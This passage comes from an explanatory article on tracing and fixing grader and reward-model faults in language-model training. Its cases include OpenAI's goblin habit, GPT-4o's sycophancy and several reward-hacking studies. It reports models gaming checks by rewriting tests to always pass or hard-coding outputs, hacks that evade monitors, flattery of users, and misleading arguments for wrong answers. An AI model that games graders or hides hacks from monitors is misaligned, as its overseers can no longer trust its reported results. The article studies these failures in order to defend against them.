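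$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

One training reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, so the failure clustered where that reward applied. OpenAI reasoned that mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly if they came from a general internet trend.

The Nerdy reward applied only where the Nerdy instruction did, and a model told to be playful might mention goblins more often without any reward for doing so. To separate the two effects, OpenAI tracked mentions during training, both with and without the instruction. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward never applied without the instruction. The instruction cannot explain a rise in answers written without it, so the habit must have spread from training on the Nerdy personality or from something else in the same run.

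This result also changes how to interpret the 78-fold difference. If both rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, so the training that OpenAI tracked did not create the clustering. Most of it must have come from the instruction itself or from earlier training. The cluster helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how much the reward contributed.

An even spread doesn't rule out the grader either. A habit that begins under one reward can spread until it no longer clusters anywhere, so this test works best on the first model to show the fault. The test also needs a lot of data, because a habit that is obvious across millions of conversations can easily be missing from a small test by hand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, describes about an hour of prompting GPT models with simple one-turn questions, none of which produced the word.

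### Matched pairs of answers

For the second test, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. An unbiased reward would do so in about half.

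Two answers to the same task can differ in many ways, though. The ones with goblins were probably more playful throughout, which the reward was supposed to favour. OpenAI also reported how often the answers with goblins scored higher, but not by how much. A stricter test would take an answer that mentions "a little goblin in the parser", change the phrase to "a little bug in the parser" and score both. If the goblin version still scores higher, the word itself raises the score. If the scores are the same, the reward favours a tone that tends to come with the word. Training can teach the model to say "goblin" in either case, because the update reinforces everything about a high-scoring answer, but the two cases need different repairs.

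*Alignment Tampering* (2026) comes closer to the strict version. It tests a reward model for a bias towards answers containing the word "AI", using 1,000 prompts absent from the reward model's training data. For each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers with similar content, one with the word and one without. The answers with "AI" averaged 5.84 and the others 5.23, and the answer with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models scored the answers with "AI" lower on average. If those answers had been better written, the outside models would probably have scored them higher too.

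The test also works when there is no separate grader. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on comparisons between answers, and the change in how likely the model is to produce an answer serves as an implicit score. In *Alignment Tampering*, this score was higher for the answer with "AI" in 74.4% of pairs.

LLM judges add a complication, because they can give different verdicts on the same answer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measure this by running an identical prompt three times and counting how often two of the verdicts disagree. They subtract that rate from the rate at which verdicts flip after a change:

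$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

If adding a feature flips 8% of a judge's verdicts, but rerunning the same prompt unchanged flips 6%, only 2 points are attributable to the feature. The direction of the flips also matters, because a feature that turns as many passes into fails as fails into passes gives the trained model no net reward for adopting it.

Holding the answer fixed and changing the rubric can show whether the rubric's wording is at fault. Weng and colleagues used this design, the reverse of the usual one, with judges that read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Some rewordings flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the judge on the same wording did. For three of the four main judges,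 the most disruptive change was moving the policy's exceptions into their own section. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording flipped no more verdicts than rerunning did.

### Automated searches for biases

Matched pairs can only test features that somebody already suspects, and few people would have suspected goblins. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, ICML 2026) uses language models to suggest features to test. The researchers wrote 20 topics, generated user prompts for each and sampled answers from several open models. After the reward model had scored the answers, a language model looked for features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, because they wanted more than the well-known ones.

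Another language model then rewrote answers to make pairs with and without each proposed feature. A feature $A$ counted as a bias if it met two conditions:

$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

Here $R(A)$ is how much the feature raises the reward model's score on average, and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the answer with the feature. The search kept the most promising features, then generated and tested variations on them.

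The target was Skywork-V2-8B, then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. One search began with spelling mistakes because a sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The reward model scored misspelled answers lower, and answers with doubled words lower still. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score. So did triple spaces, although the judge almost always chose answers with normal spacing.

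Wang and colleagues validated the method in three ways, starting with formatting biases that earlier work had studied. On a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39, in line with that work. Lists made no measurable difference on the broad mix, but they raised the score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Because a broad mix can hide a strong bias, a team running the second test should use prompts like those on which its model failed.

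The researchers also tested their candidates on new prompts. Rewriting an answer to add one feature can accidentally change other things, so they used rewriters from three companies and looked for effects that held up across them. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 met both conditions with statistical significance. These included triple spaces, unsourced quotations from officials and, for users who wanted help with unethical behaviour, descriptions of the mistakes that get people caught.

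One candidate led the researchers to a broader problem. They wrote their own description of a related feature, subtly false details about an event that never happened, and found that the feature raised the score by 2.52. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap implies people would choose the answer with the false details about 93% of the time, but the judge chose it in 15.6% of pairs.

For the third check, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards three features, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and tested whether the search's first step proposed them. It often did, even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted bias. Success depended more on how many of the sampled answers had the feature, and was highest when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal. These estimates are rough because there were only ten trials per condition.

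A search like this is limited as a diagnosis because it defines a bias by disagreement with another grader. It misses any flaw that the two graders share, and it can list features that many people would welcome. One of the 10 confirmed biases was suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory. The search can also find flaws that rarely matter in practice. Wang and colleagues note that a trained model may hardly ever write the text that triggers some of these biases. Triple spacing is probably one such bias.

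A stricter check tests a proposed reason in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two answers that a reward model scored differently and a proposed reason for the difference. It adds the feature named in the reason to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the reasons proposed by GPT-4o passed in both directions. For language models that the researchers trained on the results of such checks, 38–48% passed. Clumsy rewriting probably caused some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of why an answer scored well is still more likely to fail this check than to pass it.

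### Reused training data

By this point OpenAI had good evidence that the Nerdy reward was a source of the habit, but it was no longer the only one. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning teaches the habit again without any grader. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

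OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This only stopped people from using the setting that brought out the habit most, and left the model and the reward unchanged. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of goblins, other listed creatures and animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command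 that users can run to delete the instruction.

GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could outlast the personality setting, but not whether removing the reward works. Testing that would take a model trained without the reward from the beginning, and OpenAI's April 2026 account has no figures for one. Even if a later model were free of goblins, we wouldn't know which change removed them, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together. Two short training runs could separate the effects, one with the old reward and filtered data and the other with the new reward and unfiltered data. If goblins return only in the first run, the old reward is enough to cause them, and if they return only in the second, the unfiltered data is enough.

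### Acceptance against a held-out check

The third test uses a number that most training logs already contain, the share of answers that the grader accepts. Call it $A$. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers is good and the grader accepts a share $T$ of those. Good answers that pass then make up $aT$ of the total. The other $1-a$ are bad, and if the grader accepts a share $F$ of them, they add $(1-a)F$. So

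$$A = aT + (1-a)F, \qquad F = \frac{A - aT}{1-a}$$

In the notation used earlier for error rates, $T$ is $1-\rho^-$ and $F$ is $\rho^+$.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its grader accepts 95% of right answers throughout training. Acceptance rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while accuracy on the held-out check stays at 0.5. The share of wrong answers the grader accepts, $F$, is $(0.70 - 0.475)/0.5 = 0.45$ at the start and $(0.90 - 0.475)/0.5 = 0.85$ at the end. The apparent 20-point improvement in the training log comes from the grader accepting more wrong answers.

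By the same formula, if $F$ had stayed at 0.45, accuracy would have had to rise from 50% to 90% to bring acceptance to 0.90. With a grader this lenient, acceptance rises only 5 points for every 10-point gain in accuracy, so a team should be suspicious of a rapid rise in acceptance even before labelling any answers.

The value of $T$ can change during training, so it is best to measure it again at the end. If nobody has, acceptance and accuracy alone still give a minimum for $F$, because $T$ can't be higher than 1:

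$$F \ge \frac{A - a}{1 - a}$$

In the example the minimum is 0.80, so the conclusion hardly depends on $T$. The same calculation works on the earlier judge-hacking results. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the larger model, it eventually accepted 90% of answers, while 59% of all answers were right. So it must have passed at least 76% of the wrong ones, however it treated the right ones.

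A few hundred labels are enough to detect a change this large, but smaller changes need more. With 200 held-out problems, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the true accuracy at the end were 57%, $F$ would still be 0.83. Somebody also has to read the wrong answers that passed to find out what they have in common, because $F$ doesn't measure that.

The test can only detect faults that the held-out check measures. OpenAI reports that the goblins never showed up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric. An answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct, so a correctness check would have missed the habit.

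### GPT-4o's flattery

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a different problem, because part of the check measured the same thing as the reward. Its new reward came from users' thumbs ratings, and OpenAI also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, to judge the new model in a trial with a small group of users. Training had made the model better at earning thumbs-up ratings, so those users were likely to rate it well whether or not its answers had improved.

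OpenAI's evidence about the cause is also weaker than in the goblin case. A few days after the release, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A more cautious second post, on May 2, said the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but each may have contributed to the sycophancy. Neither post reports a comparison of matched answers or a training run without the new reward.

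Withdrawing the update also didn't show whether the grader caused the flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The restored model was less flattering. Because the rollback undid every change in the update at once, it is strong evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part.

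OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward, so the pairs in the second test need a score from the full combination of rewards, with the weights used in training. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5 (these numbers are invented). If the main reward has 80% of the weight, flattery changes the total by $0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.14$, and training discourages it. If the main reward has 60%, the total change is $+0.02$, and training encourages it. A team that tests each reward separately would get the same results in both cases, because only the weights differ.

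In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised evaluations for sycophancy and said behaviour problems could now block a launch. The LessWrong post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* objects that OpenAI never said it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The objection is fair, because new evaluations make it easier to catch a flattering model before release but don't remove the incentive to flatter.

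### Retraining with changed verdicts

The fourth test needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training and a list of the suspect verdicts. One set of training runs uses the original grader. A second set uses the same prompts and settings but reverses those verdicts. If the failure appears on new prompts after the first set of runs but not after the second, the verdicts caused it. In the clearest example, Yue and Vance changed the verdicts on twelve answers about former states.

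The runs with the original grader are essential because a short run may not reproduce the failure. Repeated runs with the changed grader also matter. If a flaw causes the failure in only half of runs, a single run would be clean 50% of the time even if the change fixed nothing, while five out of five would be clean about 3% of the time. How long each run must be depends on the flaw. In the judge-hacking study, most runs passed the halfway mark within 60 steps, but a weaker flaw could take much longer.

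A team without a list of suspect verdicts can replace the whole grader with a trusted one, as that study did in its control runs with correct answers. This shows whether the grader contributes to the failure, but not which of its verdicts are responsible.

If the failure persists after the grader's verdicts are changed, the next possible source to check is the base model. The simplest check is to measure how often the failure occurs before reinforcement learning begins. If it is just as common then, it can't have come from the grader's scores, although the grader may still be at fault for not discouraging it.

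### A task that nobody could do

A broken task can produce results much like those of a bad grader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback can unintentionally make models better at persuading people of wrong answers. One of its experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a reward model scored the result. During training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, which would fail the third test.

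Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the story. Without the story, it had no reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so $T$ and $F$ would have been nearly equal. When they are equal, the formula reduces to $A = T$ and accuracy has no effect on acceptance, which left a more convincing argument as the main thing to reward.

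The trained model was also given very little of the story. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, or pieces of words, although the model could take more than 4,000. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and in roughly 86–88% of cases the shortened text lacked enough information to determine the answer.

When Fluri and colleagues reran the original experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5% of cases, so the starting model had a fault of its own. Anyone who tested only the trained models could easily have blamed the reward model for this habit.

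They next repeated the experiment with three main changes. They used a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), prompted the model to reason before answering, and gave both the trained model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. In the original paper, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and prompt but, as in the original, withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the trained model. Accuracy ended little better than chance, so the missing text explains why training could not make the model more accurate. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which doesn't support the claim in Fluri and colleagues' summary that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking. Either the newer model or the reasoning prompt was enough to stop the decline.

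The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either, so the limits on the reward model were realistic. Fluri and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids for working out what was true. They accept the original paper's general point, that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, and dispute only whether this set-up was a fair test of it. They reran only one of the paper's set-ups and did not repeat its study with human judges. Each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days, which indicates how much computing the fourth test can require.

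The rerun restored the story to both the trained model and the reward model, so it can't show which needed it more. Giving the story to only one model at a time would separate the two effects. If only the reward model had the story, it could penalize false arguments, but the trained model would still be guessing at most answers. If only the trained model had it, that model could find the right answer but would get little reward for it. Repairing the grader alone would help in the second case but do little for accuracy in the first.

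Before running any of the four tests, a team can quickly check whether the task itself is broken. It can take a sample of prompts exactly as the model received them, after any shortening, and see whether a capable person or a stronger model can answer them. It can then check whether that person or model can grade answers using only the text the grader received.

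## What repairing only the model can and cannot do

Repairing the model is often quicker than repairing the grader, even when the tests suggest the grader is at fault. A team can leave the grader as it is and add an instruction to the prompt, fine-tune the model on clean examples or change how it trains. The repair can last if the model never trains against that grader again, but if it does, the next round of training will reward the fault just as the last one did.

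### Why a removed fault can return

For training with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the size of that push. The objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Define a new model that reweights the reference model's answers according to their scores:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any trained model $\pi$, the objective for prompt $x$ then equals

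$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model under this objective.

Now suppose the grader adds a bonus $b$ to any answer with a certain feature, and that answers with and without the feature otherwise score alike. Every answer with the feature gains an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. The odds of the feature (the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't) therefore grow by the same factor:

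$$\text{odds after training} = e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds before training}$$

With a bonus of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, $b/\beta$ is 5 and the factor is about 148. A fault in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99, which training raises to about 1.5 to 1, or 60% of answers. Suppose a team repairs the model until 0.1% of its answers show the fault. Another round of training, with the repaired model as the reference, brings the fault back to about 13%. If the next round uses the resulting model as its reference, the factor applies again and the fault reaches about 96%.

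| Share with the fault at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A repair that cuts the odds of the fault tenfold subtracts about 2.3 from the log-odds once, while the grader adds 5 in every round. Removing the bonus from the grader reduces that 5 to 0, so the fault stays at the level where the repair left it. If the next run starts from an earlier model, that model doesn't include the repair.

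The calculation describes the end point of training, and many runs stop before reaching it. It also assumes that the bonus doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, but it often does. For example, rewriting a test adds a lot of reward when the model can't solve the problem and none when it can. The result also depends on the KL penalty, since the factor grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent projects have dropped this penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

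### How rare the fault has to be

By the same formula, the repair has to reduce the fault to about one answer in 15,000 to keep it at 1% or less after one round with $b/\beta = 5$. For two rounds, it has to reduce the fault to one in 2.2 million.

Few teams test enough answers to confirm a repair that deep. If none of 1,000 test answers has the fault, the true rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval), and one round of training would raise that to 31%.

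The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores sampling. A model learns only from the answers it produces. At 256 answers per step, a fault that occurs once in a million answers appears about once in 3,900 steps. A run of 300 steps has roughly a 7% chance of producing it at least once, and a single rewarded answer changes the model very little. So a repair that makes the fault rare enough can last, even though the grader still rewards the fault.

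The repair may not need to go that far. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues' experiments on junk answers, no model learned a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step. At 256 answers per step, a fault in 0.1% of answers has an exposure of at most 0.26, so it might well stay rare even though the formula predicts 13%. But that threshold comes from small models and one kind of exploit. Exposure also rises with batch size, so at 8,192 answers per step, the same fault could have an exposure of about eight.

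### Training resumed against the same grader

A direct test would be to repair a model with a known fault, resume training against the unchanged grader and measure how much of the fault returns. Clean experiments of this kind are hard to find. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it varies how often the starting model has seen cheating instead of repairing a model that has learned to cheat.

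The task is a number game in which the model combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can rewrite both. The reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by solving the puzzle, replacing it with an easier one, or making the test pass whatever the answer is.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly on this reward. Two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the actual puzzle instead, although the same loopholes were open to them.

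The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, around 1.2% of which involved cheating. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated, but most of them learned to cheat when the researchers trained them on the same reward as before. By the end of that training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

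The models had similar, near-zero rates of cheating before reinforcement learning, whichever of the two outcomes followed, which is a concern for anyone checking a repair. However, none of these models had learned to cheat and then unlearned it, so the study can't show whether a repaired model is as resistant as one that never had the fault.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) recorded a fault that faded and returned within a single run, without any repair. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the test function. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own code failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, usually without success, so a check at step 20 would have suggested that they had stopped cheating. Then they began rewriting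 the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

Whether and how soon the repaired models went back to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn from honest work. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner. A repair is therefore more likely to last on tasks the model can already do reasonably well.

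### Instructions, clean data and filters

An instruction in the prompt, such as the one OpenAI gave Codex about creatures, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It helps only when it is in the prompt and only as far as the model follows it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested instructions on models that had already learned a fault. They trained Gemma 2B on mathematics questions in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. They then tried seven warnings that the user might be mistaken, and even the best made only a minor difference.

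Fine-tuning on clean data changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily remove a tendency it already has. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing coding tasks, after removing every record an LLM judge had labelled as a hack. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading. On ordinary prompts, it hacked fewer than about 5% of them. When prompted to subvert the task, it hacked roughly 30%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues point out that obeying such a prompt isn't clearly a fault, but the result suggests that training on clean examples can leave behind a tendency that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

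Filtering removes bad answers before the model learns from them, but only those the filter detects. Khalifa and colleagues filtered o4-mini's solutions by keeping only those that passed the test. The cheating solutions passed too, so they ended up in the training data.

A filter that doesn't rely on the flawed grader can still fail by missing too many hacks. Ward and colleagues simulated a filter that caught one in five hacks in a training set where half the records contained them, which left hacks in about 44% of the remaining records. Of the model versions they tested on ordinary prompts, only the one trained on the filtered data and the one trained with no protection hacked more than about 5% of tasks.

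When a filter discards bad answers during reinforcement learning, the model can learn the faults that the filter misses. Ward and colleagues built six toy tasks for SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned an extra 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". A monitor detected the last three words but not "indeed". Across the six tasks, when the researchers discarded the answers the monitor flagged, the models still hacked the reward, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect.

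### Early stopping and limits on the update

A team can also stop training before the fault takes over, but it may have little time. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and the training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The table gives the true reward, measured with the loophole removed, at its highest during the run and after one and two passes through the training data.

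| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (1) | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions (5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions (10) | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 0.505, not far below the best result in the table. Early stopping can therefore work well for a team that runs a held-out check often enough to notice the peak. But the stopped model may already have begun to learn the loophole. If it has, and the next round starts from it, that round begins with a model more likely to show the fault than the original was.

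The other rows are methods that restrict how training can change the model. The KL penalty, which limits how far the model can move, belongs to the same family. Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues propose as a replacement, penalizes steepness instead:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma \left\| \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $J(\phi)$ is its expected score from the grader, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J(\phi)$ is large when a small change to the parameters would change the score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie on steep, narrow peaks in the score. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of its exact formatting, and a slightly different format would lose that score. A model that stays where the gradient is small should encounter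 fewer of these grading errors.

They tested the idea by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with a larger Qwen model, which could see the correct answers, as the judge. In ordinary training the gradient grew sharply just as true reward collapsed, but with regularization true reward kept improving. They also report that regularization gave better results than a KL penalty across several other tasks.

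Gradient regularization did much worse in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where it slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show the method keeps a model away from broad, flat regions where the grader is wrong. That limitation probably explains the result, since a loophole that works on every problem could easily create such a region.

Deng and colleagues' own method restricts the direction of updates. They first train the model briefly on clean worked examples and find the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. With one direction, the run did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps. With five or ten, it stayed free of hacking for about 200 steps. Giving the model more room to learn therefore shortened the protection. The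 result is promising but preliminary because it comes from one small model and one loophole. The method also needs clean examples of the task.

### Inoculation prompting and recontextualization

Other methods let the model encounter the grader's fault in training but change what the model learns from it. They are the best evidence that a model can stay sound even if nobody repairs the grader.

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the fault to the training prompts and drops the request when people use the model. For example, when the training data contain code that cheats by working only on the visible test, Wichers and colleagues add an instruction to write such code. The cheating code then follows the instruction, which already makes it likely, so training changes the model less. As a result, the model learns less about what to do when nobody asks for cheating.

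In their main experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming examples that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. They tried four inoculation prompts, and with two of them the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It probably learned the format and syntax of a good answer from the examples without learning to cheat. All four prompts worked better than training normally and adding a good instruction afterwards.

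Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one against using C#, worked much less well. This suggests that the content of the instructions matters, not just the change of prompt between training and use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training.

Wichers and colleagues also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and a false association between restaurants' ambiance and favourable reviews. The method was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked for sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. A useful guide is to choose the prompt that most strongly produces the fault in the model before training. In four of the five cases they tested, prompts that produced the fault more strongly tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.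 The guide didn't work in the fifth case because the starting model didn't follow instructions.

The method also requires somebody to know about the fault in order to request it. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with more training. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that told them to be malicious and evil. The trained models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts, and under a prompt that encouraged them to be politically incorrect. The politically incorrect prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Inoculation had apparently tied the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it, so a team that tests such a model only with its default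 prompt could wrongly conclude that it is aligned.

Wichers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning, because the prompt encourages the model to produce more of the fault, so the grader has more of it to reward. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but also cites evidence that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Inoculating earlier in training is also only partly effective. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it cut the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky advice from 0.49 to 0.21.

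Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with the sampling problem by using two prompts. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the fault, such as an instruction not to edit the tests, and the grader scores them as usual. The update then treats those answers as replies to a prompt that permits editing the tests. If the model edited the tests and earned a reward, it learns to do so mainly when it has permission. If it earned the reward honestly, it learns to be honest even when allowed to cheat. The discouraging prompt also reduces the number of cheating answers that reach the grader.

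### Confining the fault to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method that keeps the fault in a separate part of the model. Before reinforcement learning begins, they freeze the original weights and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter for the behaviour they want to keep and a "forget" adapter for the behaviour they want to remove.

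A monitor checks each answer for known hacks. If it flags an answer, training updates only the forget adapter, by twice the usual amount. Otherwise, training updates both adapters. The model also trains on a separate set of tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it can work without the forget adapter, which the researchers delete after training. The monitor never changes a score, so the model earns no extra reward for evading it.

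The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on a version of the Countdown task, after fine-tuning that left it hacking 4.7% of the time. The monitor caught answers that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed two other hacks. With ordinary training, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. Penalizing flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of answers, and the monitor flagged none of them.

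With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it and led to worse task performance, though it matched GRAFT when only half the prompts allowed hacks. The routing was essential, because a version that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one still hacked about 22% of the time.

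Ward and colleagues think the undetected hacks didn't develop in this experiment because a model already earning full reward from one hack gains little by finding another. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy tasks the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, and they still became less common once the forget adapter was removed. The adapter may have learned something general about hacking that applied to both detected and undetected hacks.

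The largest model tested was Qwen3-32B, trained with supervised fine-tuning on the agents' coding records. When the prompt told the model to subvert the task, the version trained with GRAFT hacked none of the 99 test tasks, while the version trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30%. On ordinary prompts, GRAFT had no clear advantage, and the version without routing solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

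GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the model starts producing only hacks during training, it has no honest answers to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted. Deleting the adapter also won't help if what it learned about detected hacks doesn't extend to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors, not LLM judges. They did not compare GRAFT with recontextualization.

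Inoculation prompting and GRAFT protect the training run in which a team uses them. None of these studies tested whether the fault returns when the cleaned model is then trained in the ordinary way against the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues' models had almost no visible cheating before ordinary training brought it out, so a team that relies on either method should expect to use it in every later run.

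### Whether a repaired model is repaired

A model can also stop showing a fault for a reason that won't last. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examines models that act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one test, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

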